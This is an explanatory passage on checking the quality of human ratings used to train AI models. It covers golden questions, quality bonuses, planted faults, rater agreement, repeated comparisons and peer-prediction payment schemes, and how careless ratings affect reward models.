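In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study this problem with a principal–agent model. The company announces the pay scheme, and the rater then chooses an effort level, θ, between 0 and 1. In one version, θ is the share of comparisons the rater judges properly instead of guessing, as in the table. In another, θ multiplies the difference in quality between the two answers. If the better answer deserves a 1.4 and the worse one a 0.6, the rater picks the better one 69% of the time when θ is 1, 60% when it is 0.5, and 50% when it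 is 0.

The company cannot see θ, so it estimates it from the rater's answers to n golden questions, choosing the value that makes those answers most likely. It pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The rater weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort.

If a rater's effort never changes and is above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck shrinks exponentially as the test gets longer. For example, if ten extra questions halve that chance, 100 extra questions cut it about a thousandfold.

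Real raters can adjust their effort to the test. On a long test, someone who works well above the pass mark is almost certain to pass, and easing off a little barely lowers that chance, so the rater does best to ease off until they are just above the mark. A company that wants a particular level of effort therefore has to set the mark just below that level, and the longer the test, the smaller the gap has to be. In the simplest case Liu and colleagues analyze, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of test questions. As a result, a rater who works exactly as hard as the company wants is always close enough to the mark to lose the bonus over a few unlucky answers.

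Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of such an unlucky fail shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, and that in some cases no pass-or-fail bonus can do better. Going from 10 questions to 100 divides the chance by about four and a half, and going from 100 to 1,000 divides it by a little under four. Each golden question takes as long as a real comparison and usually adds nothing new to the training data. At $2 a task, a test of 1,000 questions would cost $2,000 per rater. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred.

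Their result depends on raters disliking risk, as most people do. If raters did not mind risk, a single question with a large enough bonus would be enough in theory. A company could also pay a little for each correct answer to a golden question instead of one bonus for reaching a pass mark. The gap between its results and what it could achieve by seeing the rater's effort directly would then shrink faster, at a rate of 1/n. But Liu and colleagues warn that this gives the company less control over how much effort the rater chooses.

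### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their theory. The answer should be certain, because a rater who disagrees with the expected answer on a close call may have thought harder than one who agrees. The question should also look like the ordinary tasks, or raters can be careful only on the tests.

To find such questions cheaply, they use a reward model. If p is its predicted chance that people would prefer the first answer, the certainty score is 2 × |p − ½|. A prediction of 69% scores 0.38, and one of 99% scores 0.98. They tried this on six collections of comparisons. In most of them, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the 10% of comparisons with the highest certainty scores. The recorded preferences in one collection, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so that result shows only that two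 models agree.

They then hired 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine tasks. Two of the tasks were golden questions, for which a reward model had given one answer a probability of more than 99.99% of being the safer one. For 45 of the raters, these two looked like any other comparison. The other 45 saw them with an extra line in the prompt, which said that this was an attention check and which answer to select. All the raters knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on the checks.

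| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven tasks: raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better raters from worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts. But the difference between the two gaps is small, about 0.3 of a task per rater over seven tasks, and with 45 people in each group it could easily be due to chance.

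The instructed checks were also flawed because a careful rater could fail them. In one published example, the prompt asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the extra line told raters to select the response that explained how. Anyone who followed the main instruction to pick the safer response failed the check.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that people who miss clear questions also tend to do worse on other tasks, so the questions help to find careless raters. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the ordinary-looking questions had a stronger influence on how raters behaved, but their experiment can't show that, because every rater faced golden questions and could earn the bonus. They would have needed a group without the test to learn whether it made anyone read more closely.

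### Does a bonus for quality produce more care?

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), an older set of experiments, did include such groups. The researchers randomly varied the pay they offered Mechanical Turk workers. In one task, workers earned 50 cents for proofreading an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who weren't offered the bonus. A similar offer also helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures.

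The terms of the offer affected how many mistakes workers found. A bonus of five cents had almost no effect. Requiring workers to find 100% of the mistakes brought no significant gain, perhaps because some gave up. Workers who needed to find five mistakes found 1.9 fewer than workers who needed to find 25% of what others had found, although both targets came to about five. The second group did not know how many mistakes there were and may have kept looking to be sure of reaching the target. A platform that announces a low, exact pass mark could likewise get less careful work than one that leaves raters a little unsure of how much is enough.

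Some workers received the extra dollar with no conditions, and they also found 1.3 more mistakes. Ho and colleagues think that people on Mechanical Turk always expect an employer to reject very poor work, so higher pay gives them more to lose. In support of this, workers who knew that finding a single mistake was enough to secure their basic pay found 1.5 fewer than those who did not know the threshold. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with average pay of 97 cents, compared with $1.50 when everyone received the dollar.

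Ho and colleagues also tried two transcription tasks that resemble golden questions more closely. Workers typed out two handwritten passages, knowing that the researchers would check one of them against a correct version but not knowing which. Others transcribed ten short audio clips, of which the researchers would check five. The bonus made no significant difference in either task. Workers were already 95% accurate on the handwriting, which left little room to improve. They were only 75% accurate on the audio, whose speakers had heavy accents, but apparently could not do better by trying harder.

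People who took longer did better work in the proofreading and picture tasks, but not in the transcription tasks. A bonus for raters should therefore help where extra minutes improve the judgment, as when a rater can look up how long cooked rice keeps. It will do little for a rater who doesn't know enough chemistry to follow either answer. Ho and colleagues advise first running a small trial at flat pay to see whether slower workers do better work.

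These experiments predate modern chatbots. A worker who wanted the proofreading bonus today could paste the article into a chatbot, so a bonus for right answers may now encourage workers to copy a chatbot's corrections as well as to work more carefully.

### What golden questions miss

The pass-mark example assumed that a rater who guesses on one task in five picks those tasks at random. But people who want to save effort tend to skimp on the hardest tasks, as Herz and Zihlmann noted of their lacrosse labellers. Suppose a rater judges the easy four-fifths of comparisons carefully and guesses on the hard fifth. If all ten golden questions are easy, that rater passes 91% of the time, as often as someone who is careful throughout.

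Golden questions need certain answers, so it is hard to avoid choosing easy ones. Selecting the comparisons a reward model is most confident about will tend to pick the easiest in the collection. In the Prolific experiment, too, the seven tasks that measured accuracy had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show whether golden questions predict good judgment on close calls.

Raters may also learn to recognise the tests. A platform that reuses 50 golden questions shows them to hundreds of people, while an ordinary comparison may go to only one or two. Raters who compare notes online can soon identify the repeated tasks. Liu and colleagues cite research from 2018 on this kind of attack and warn that a small stock of questions makes it easier. A blatant fault in an answer can also give a test away if ordinary answers are mostly sensible.

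Another danger of using a reward model to choose the questions is that raters then earn the bonus for agreeing with that model. A model that overrates fluent, friendly answers might be 99% sure that the answer giving two weeks as the storage time for cooked rice is better. Used as a golden question, this comparison would penalise raters who looked up the storage time and reward those who chose by tone. If the platform then dismissed raters with low scores, it would gradually lose the people best placed to correct the model. Liu and colleagues suggest using the reward model only to list candidate questions, which experts then filter. That should help, provided the experts check the facts instead of relying on the model's confidence.

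A rater who copies a chatbot's choices would probably do well on such a test too, since models are likely to agree on clear cases. Golden questions can catch someone clicking at random, but they are a weak defence against raters who use chatbots, which platforms now worry about.

A company can avoid some of these problems by making its own hard questions. An expert could take two good answers to the same prompt and put a subtle mistake into one of them, much as Ho and colleagues inserted spelling mistakes. The company then knows which answer is worse, but raters have to work to find the mistake. Each question takes expert time to write and tests only whether raters notice that kind of mistake. Many comparisons depend on taste or emphasis, which inserted mistakes cannot test.

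### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Raters who check AI output before someone uses it face a different difficulty. If the system is good, nearly everything they see is fine.

In other kinds of search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

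*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people could tell them from harmless items about as well as when they were more common, but wanted much more evidence before reporting one. This increase in the evidence people wanted may be smaller than the paper's average suggests, because small studies tended to find the largest effects.

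For example, suppose a reviewer's suspicion that a text is faulty averages 0 for sound texts and 2.5 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A reviewer who flags everything above 1.25 misses 11% of the faults and wrongly flags 11% of the sound texts. A reviewer who flags only texts above 2 misses 31% of the faults but wrongly flags only 2% of the sound texts. In a batch of 1,000 texts with ten faults, the second reviewer finds about seven faults instead of nine and raises 23 false alarms instead of 105, though both may read equally carefully. If every flag means filling in a form or arguing with an engineer, most people will move towards the higher threshold.

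Inattention probably also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

Watching reviewers may not be enough to keep them from missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses caused by targets being rare. Showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help, and making them wait before answering did not remove the effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although how often a target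 appeared still mattered more than the reward.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, and only one improved detection. It inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, which can cause problems in a job like radiology.

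### Planted targets in the laboratory

Becker and colleagues tested a version that would fit more easily into a working day, scattering planted targets throughout the task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one part of the experiment, about half the students were also shown 50 planted Ts, each followed by a message showing where the T had been. They found more of the ordinary Ts when the planted ones were present, and false alarms stayed very rare.

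The benefit depended on which targets were planted. In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A later experiment used one letter for 80% of the planted targets and the other for 20%. Students found 78.9% of the ordinary targets with the more often planted letter, up from 70.5% without planting. For the less often planted letter, the rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter they had met most often, which may explain the difference.

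Half the students in that last experiment received no feedback on the planted targets, but planting still helped them. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend telling people when they miss a planted target, because it can't change their expectations if they don't know it was there.

This advice is consistent with the findings of Caruso and colleagues, who linked feedback after every trial to a larger shift towards reporting nothing. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing, whereas feedback only on planted targets reminds them that there are things to find. An immediate message about a missed fault should therefore be more useful to someone reviewing AI output than a tick after every correct approval.

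### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports routinely use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it presses a button and learns at once that the threat was fake, then looks at the bag again without it. The software records every hit and miss.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. The target was to add a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. They wanted to know how many fake threats it takes to measure a person's skill. They used a statistic called reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck.

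A common rule is that reliability should reach 0.7 for rough sorting and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. Averaged over the eight half-years in the data, a screener had to see 125 fake threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

and this formula matched the airport's data closely.

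By the same formula, if 100 fake threats give a reliability of 0.7, ten give only 0.19, so about four-fifths of the differences between people's scores would be luck. Raters probably differ more than trained screeners do, because some of them may be guessing, and ten questions are enough to expose a guesser. But a platform that ranks its ordinary raters by their scores on ten golden questions, and gives the best projects to those at the top, may be rewarding mostly luck.

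Screeners' scores on fake threats predict their performance on real ones if the scores are based on enough fake threats. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these. A screener whose score on fake threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of success, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The work of Liu and colleagues includes no comparable study linking raters' scores on golden questions to their judgment on hard comparisons.

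Over the four years, the screeners' average detection rate rose above 90%. With most of them scoring near the top, the scores became less useful for telling them apart. The number of fake threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to retire the images that nearly everyone catches.

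Some screeners say they can recognise a fake threat image because it looks artificial, for instance when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) used 83 screeners and 600 images from a large European airport to test how much this matters. About one image in six had this kind of giveaway. They estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fakes without the giveaways, instead of 11.7%.

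A much larger distortion came from fakes that appeared in nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the official score overstates how well screeners would detect a real threat. Likewise, a company that tests its raters should worry more about whether its golden questions are as hard as the real work than about small oddities in them.

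Some evidence suggests that fake threats improve screeners' performance as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. They add that much of the data on screeners' performance is classified, so outside researchers cannot easily tell which settings work best.

### Planting faults in AI output

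A company could test its reviewers in the same way. Someone changes a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 in a correct translation of a medicine leaflet and puts it in the queue. If the reviewer approves it, the software immediately points out the error and withdraws the text before it reaches a customer. A reviewer who approves everything unread would miss every planted error, which would reveal the problem more clearly than any record of clicks or hours. But none of the experiments on planted targets involved people reviewing AI output, and reading a leaflet is a different job from scanning a picture of a suitcase, so the airport figures are only a rough guide to what would happen.

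A reviewer who checks 200 texts a day, with faults planted in 3% of them, meets six planted faults a day. If the airport's averages applied, a company would need about four working weeks of results to reach a reliability of 0.7, and about seven to reach the 0.8 it should want before cutting anyone's pay.

The kind of fault planted may matter more than the number. The T and O experiments suggest that if a company plants only wrong figures, its reviewers could get better at catching wrong figures but no better at noticing a missing warning. AI mistakes vary far more than two letters do, and they can change whenever the company updates its model. A sensible company would therefore copy its planted faults from mistakes that audits had recently found in real output, and it would have to keep renewing them.

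An alternative to hidden test questions is a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Two reviewers also need no stock of fake cases, but they cost far more, and the evidence on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect is mixed, according to Becker and colleagues.

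Planted faults can also help a company estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss, which a second reviewer cannot easily do. Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted faults and also find 14 real ones. If real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably around 20 real faults, and six reached customers. If real faults are harder to spot, as they were at the airport, more than six reached customers.

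## What can be checked when there is no agreed right answer?

A company can plant a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet because it knows the right one. But it knows of no right choice between two correct answers to the rice question when one gives the storage time in a sentence and the other adds a page on how bacteria grow. A busy cook may prefer the short answer and a nervous cook the long one, and neither is mistaken.

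The company can still compare a rater's choice with other raters' choices, with an expert's, or with the same rater's choice on another day. These checks can all expose people who click at random, but they are much worse at telling a careful person with an unusual opinion from a careless one. Paying raters to agree can also teach them to report what they expect others to say. Some of the evidence comes from real ratings of AI answers, but the main tests of payment schemes used a game about Halloween sweets and a survey about sushi.

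### Why careful raters disagree

People want different things from an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical question but annoys people in casual conversation. Raters can also read the same instruction differently. To one rater "helpful" means informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third actionable, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on people's ratings.)

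Hiring experts does not guarantee agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined how mental health experts judged AI safety and traced their disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings cannot reconcile.

Raters sometimes disagree because the task asks them for one verdict on two qualities. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) discusses two answers to someone who asks how to become a serial killer. The safer answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the more "helpful" one is complete and well organised. A rater who has to name one winner must decide which quality matters more. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work. They approved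 at least 90% of that sample when the questions were separate and less than 80% when there was only one.

### What agreement between raters shows

A company measures inter-rater agreement by sending the same comparison to several people and counting how often they make the same choice. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so analysts often correct for chance. They subtract the chance rate from the observed rate, then divide by one minus the chance rate. If raters choose each side equally often, 76% agreement becomes (0.76 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.52.

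| Raters | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-3 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Anthropic, early work | 63% | 0.26 |
| Dai and colleagues, overall preference | 62% | 0.23 |
| Dai and colleagues, helpfulness only | 69% | 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues, safety only | 67% | 0.33 |

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives the figures for the two companies. OpenAI had selected raters who agreed with one another, so its 76% partly reflects whom it hired.

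These agreement rates are all several years old, and no single figure describes the present because agreement depends heavily on how close the answers are in quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined four more recent collections of comparisons. In three of them, most pairs were close calls, while in the fourth most had a clear winner. Close calls will probably become more common as chatbots improve and both answers in a pair become good.

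A low agreement rate does not show why raters disagree. Careful raters who split 74 to 26 on every comparison would agree about 62% of the time, and so would raters who all held the same opinion but guessed on just over half their tasks.

Agreement checks are fairly cheap. A second rating doubles the price of a comparison, but a company can collect second ratings for only a sample of comparisons and doesn't need an expert to provide them. Raters can game the check without talking to each other by choosing the answer they think others will prefer, such as the longer or friendlier one.

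### Checking against an expert

An expert who rates a sample of the same comparisons should be a better yardstick than another rater. Liu and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the golden-question research, calculated how much an expert's opinion reveals about η, the share of comparisons a rater judges carefully instead of tossing a coin. If p is the chance that a careful person prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does, then the rater and the expert agree with probability

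½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

On a close call, p and q are both near a half, so the last term is close to zero whatever the rater does. If p and q are both 70%, a rater who is always careful matches the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the tasks matches 56.4% of the time. If both are 95%, those rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, which are much easier to tell apart.

The number of audits a company needs therefore depends heavily on the material. Liu and colleagues estimate that reducing the error to a reasonable level on the three collections full of close calls takes 100 to 500 audited comparisons per rater. This is a best case because it assumes the company knows exactly how opinion divides on each comparison. They give the example of a rater who produces 1,000 ratings a week. Assessing that rater weekly would mean auditing several hundred of those ratings. A company that could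 pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

The test also measures how well raters match the expert's taste. Raters who learn that the expert likes short answers can raise their scores by choosing them, even if their judgment has not improved.

### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose a self-consistency check instead. The company slips some comparisons into a rater's queue a second time and counts how often the two choices match. A rater who prefers short answers should prefer them both times, so this check does not penalise unusual tastes.

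In the model, a rater who guesses matches their own earlier choice half the time. A careful rater matches it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The overall match rate is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

The formula no longer depends on how close the comparison is. The table applies both formulas to a rater who is always careful and to one who guesses on a fifth of the tasks. The last column gives roughly how many checks a company would need to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

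| Check | Match rate if always careful | Match rate if guessing on a fifth | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear comparisons (95% prefer one answer) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Expert, close comparisons (70% prefer one answer) | 58.0% | 56.4% | 10,000 |
| Repeats, careful rater changes 1% of choices | 99.0% | 89.2% | 60 |
| Repeats, careful rater changes 20% of choices | 80.0% | 74.0% | 530 |

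At $2 a comparison, 60 repeats would cost $120 per rater. Liu and colleagues calculated that repeats beat expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, with the biggest advantage where opinion was most evenly divided. No raters judged anything twice for this calculation. The researchers used reward models to estimate how people would divide, and assumed values for δ. One set of results used a δ of 0.02, which means careful raters change only 1% of their choices.

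Real raters may be much less steady. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI answers, where the same person had scored nearly the same prompt and answer twice. In 20% of them, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In a second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency in 36% of cases, but that figure includes pairs of prompts that differed in harm. When both prompts meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words.

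These are scores rather than choices between two answers, and a score could often change by 15 points without changing which answer is preferred, so comparisons may well be steadier. The assumption that careful people change only 1% of their choices still looks optimistic, and the table shows how quickly the advantage of repeats shrinks if they change more.

Inconsistency also doesn't always mean that a rater is lazy. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Few people have a considered view on, for example, how good a greeting is. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up when asked, as survey researchers have observed since the 1960s.

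Removing inconsistent raters can change the majority's judgment as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed that judgment on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Part of this link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

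Repeats are also easy to game, because the formula works only if careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer passes every time while reading almost nothing. Someone who copies a chatbot's choices would pass most of the time. Swapping the positions of the two answers catches a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who picks the longer answer or copies a chatbot. Raters who recognise a repeated comparison can also try to remember what they chose before.

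### Paying people for what others report

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for questions that nobody can mark. It pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, with the amounts set so that honesty pays best as long as everyone else is honest. One such scheme appears in *Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao and colleagues. Applied to a comparison between answers A and B, it would pay a rater as follows:

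| The rater reports | Another rater reports A | Another rater reports B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| B | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The scheme relies on a person's own opinion being evidence about other people's. Suppose a rater who prefers A expects another rater to prefer A 59% of the time. Reporting A earns 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or about $0.93 on average, while reporting B earns $0.67. Someone who prefers B has reason to think that A is less popular. If they put the chance that another rater prefers A at 34%, they earn $1.02 on average by reporting B and $0.58 by reporting A, so both raters do best by reporting what they actually prefer.

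This works only if raters' expectations follow their own opinions closely enough. With these payments, anyone who thinks another rater is more than 48% likely to report A earns more by reporting A, whatever they think of the answers. A rater who prefers B but knows most people prefer A therefore has a reason to lie. The scheme also assumes that raters care only about the money and that forming an honest opinion takes no effort.

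Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by being the only one to depart from it, but it isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always reports A, each rater earns $1.50, and if everyone always reports B, each earns $1.20. If everyone reports honestly, each earns only about $0.91.

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested what people would do in a game played by more than 3,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. Children in the game visit one of two kinds of house, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player secretly receives a sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays them according to what the others say. Most groups had three or four players, who played 20 or 30 rounds together and could see what the others had claimed in earlier rounds.

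When players could earn more by agreeing on a false answer than by being honest, most did so. The researchers then tried payments that removed the simplest kind of false consensus or made it less profitable. Players stopped reporting the same sweet every time but still did not report truthfully. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

The game differs from rating in ways that probably made peer prediction look worse. The instructions presented false claims as acceptable, and the same players met repeatedly. Players also only had to look at a sweet to answer honestly, so the payments had no chance to reduce laziness. Peer prediction has worked elsewhere. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists under a related scheme admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did.

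### When everyone uses the same shortcut

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a way to pay raters for comparisons that gives them nothing if they all click the same button. It adds a third answer, C, to the two being compared, A and B. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater prefers A to B, that suggests A is strong and B weak, so C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A.

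Let x be +1 if the rater reports that A beats B and −1 if the rater reports the opposite. Define y in the same way for a colleague's report on whether C beats B, and z for another colleague's report on whether C beats A. The rater earns xy − xz points. Suppose a rater who prefers A expects colleagues to report that C beats B 60% of the time and that C beats A 40% of the time. Then y averages 0.2 and z averages −0.2, so the rater averages 0.4 points for reporting honestly and −0.4 for lying. The average is zero if everyone answers at random or always names the first answer.

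Chen and colleagues tried the formula on an existing survey in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. With the real rankings, more than 75% would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half when random choices replaced them. Nobody received these payments, so the test shows that the formula rewards real opinions but not that it would change anyone's behaviour. The 249 people were also unusually similar. All were women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking, and most had grown up in the same parts of Japan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when opinion is polarised, because a person whose pay depends on people with opposite tastes may do better by lying.

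It can also fail when raters share a shortcut. Suppose they all pick the longer answer, even though length is unrelated to quality. If A is longer than B, then C will be longer than B two-thirds of the time and longer than A one-third of the time. Each rater earns an average of 0.67 points while reading almost nothing, compared with 0.4 for honest judgment in the earlier example.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. If people can see easily noticed cues such as length or formatting, no payment based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty pays everyone best, unless the company already knows how opinions are distributed. They recommend a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator checks a random fraction of the work, and the company pays for agreement on that fraction and a flat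 rate for everything else. They show that this needs fewer expert checks than combining expert checks with peer prediction. But their proof assumes that the work, such as a student essay, has a true quality that a trusted evaluator can estimate without bias. When the choice between two answers is a matter of taste, the company is again comparing raters with one expert's opinion.

A company can still remove the reward for a shortcut it knows about. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that does this for raters who copy a chatbot's choices. It groups together comparisons on which the chatbot made the same choice. Within a group, a rater gains a point if their answer on one comparison matches a colleague's answer on it, and loses a point if that answer matches the colleague's answer on a different comparison.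 For a rater who copies the chatbot, the gains and losses cancel out.

The same calculation should work for length, using only comparisons in which, say, the first answer is longer. But the score is much less reliable against a rater who forms an honest opinion and then selectively blends it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of cheating rarer.

### An honest dissenter can score below a guesser

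Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Someone who tosses a coin without reading either answer will agree with another rater half the time, while someone who honestly prefers B will agree only 30% of the time. On comparisons like this one, an agreement score therefore ranks the honest rater below the coin-tosser.

If the company pays for agreement, dissenters can raise their match rate from 30% to 70% by reporting A. If they all did so, agreement would rise from 58% to 100%. The ratings would then show a unanimous preference that does not exist, and a manager would probably take the higher agreement as a sign of better work.

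The Halloween game is the closest test of this behaviour, and people in it ignored their private information when a false consensus paid better. It does not show how often raters would do the same, since they seldom see one another's choices. But a rater who loses work after a few unpopular judgments may start guessing what the majority thinks, even without seeing other raters' choices.

Disagreement between raters can also depend on their social group. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites DICES, a collection of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted substantial disagreement. A platform that drops raters for disagreeing could therefore unintentionally remove many of the raters in a particular group.

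A company still needs to check agreement, because if it accepts every answer as a valid opinion, it has no defence against random clicking. Unlike random clickers, people with unusual tastes usually agree with everyone else when one answer is plainly worse. Scoring agreement only on such comparisons, as golden questions do, should therefore catch random clickers without punishing much honest dissent.

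Showing a rater the same close call twice can add information. A rater who disagrees with colleagues but makes the same choice both times may hold a real minority opinion or be following a shortcut, and someone has to look at the work or ask for reasons to find out which. A rater who matches neither their colleagues nor their own earlier choices is probably guessing or has no opinion. Neither comparison would catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the instructions.

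### Keeping disagreement in the data

The easiest way to reduce disagreement among raters is often to ask them a better question. Dai and colleagues raised agreement by having raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, without pressing anyone to conform. Each rating also became more informative, because it recorded which quality the rater was judging.

Companies could also let raters say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know", which suggests many would otherwise invent an opinion. Raters who want to save effort would be tempted to choose this option, just as the lacrosse labellers were tempted to mark pictures unreadable, so a company would have to check how often raters used it on easy comparisons.

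When the disagreement is real, a company can record the share of raters who preferred each answer instead of only the majority's choice. That takes many more ratings. If 70% of people prefer A, it takes about 80 raters to estimate that share to within ten percentage points, which would cost $160 at $2 per rating. Few companies would pay that for every comparison, but they could do it for a sample of contested ones.

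The company must then decide what to do with the divided opinions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes training methods that adapt to individual users or take account of different groups of raters, but warns that even these can lose the disagreement if they end by choosing one acceptable answer as the target. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a problem that arises earlier. A company that preserves every difference in ratings will also preserve one person's inconsistency, such as the scores of 10 and 100 that one rater gave to the same greeting.

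## What do careless or rushed ratings do to the AI system trained on them?

One rater's scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting would do little harm on their own, because random errors tend to cancel in a large collection of ratings. Errors do much more damage when many raters make the same one, for instance by picking the longer answer without reading either. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct these shared errors.

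Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted some of the ratings in an existing dataset, then trained a model on it. These experiments measure the damage bad ratings do, but none tests whether timing or tracking raters leads to bad ratings. One well-known study used human evaluators with time limits, but other researchers dispute what it shows.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

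Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B by 80% to 20%, and a fifth of all ratings are coin flips. A then gets 64% of all ratings from the careful ones (four-fifths of 80%) and 10% from the coin flips, so it still leads B by 74% to 26%.

A reward model trained on these ratings would put A about 1.05 points ahead instead of 1.39, so the right answer would still score higher. The main drawback for the company is that it needs nearly twice as many ratings to be equally sure that A is ahead.

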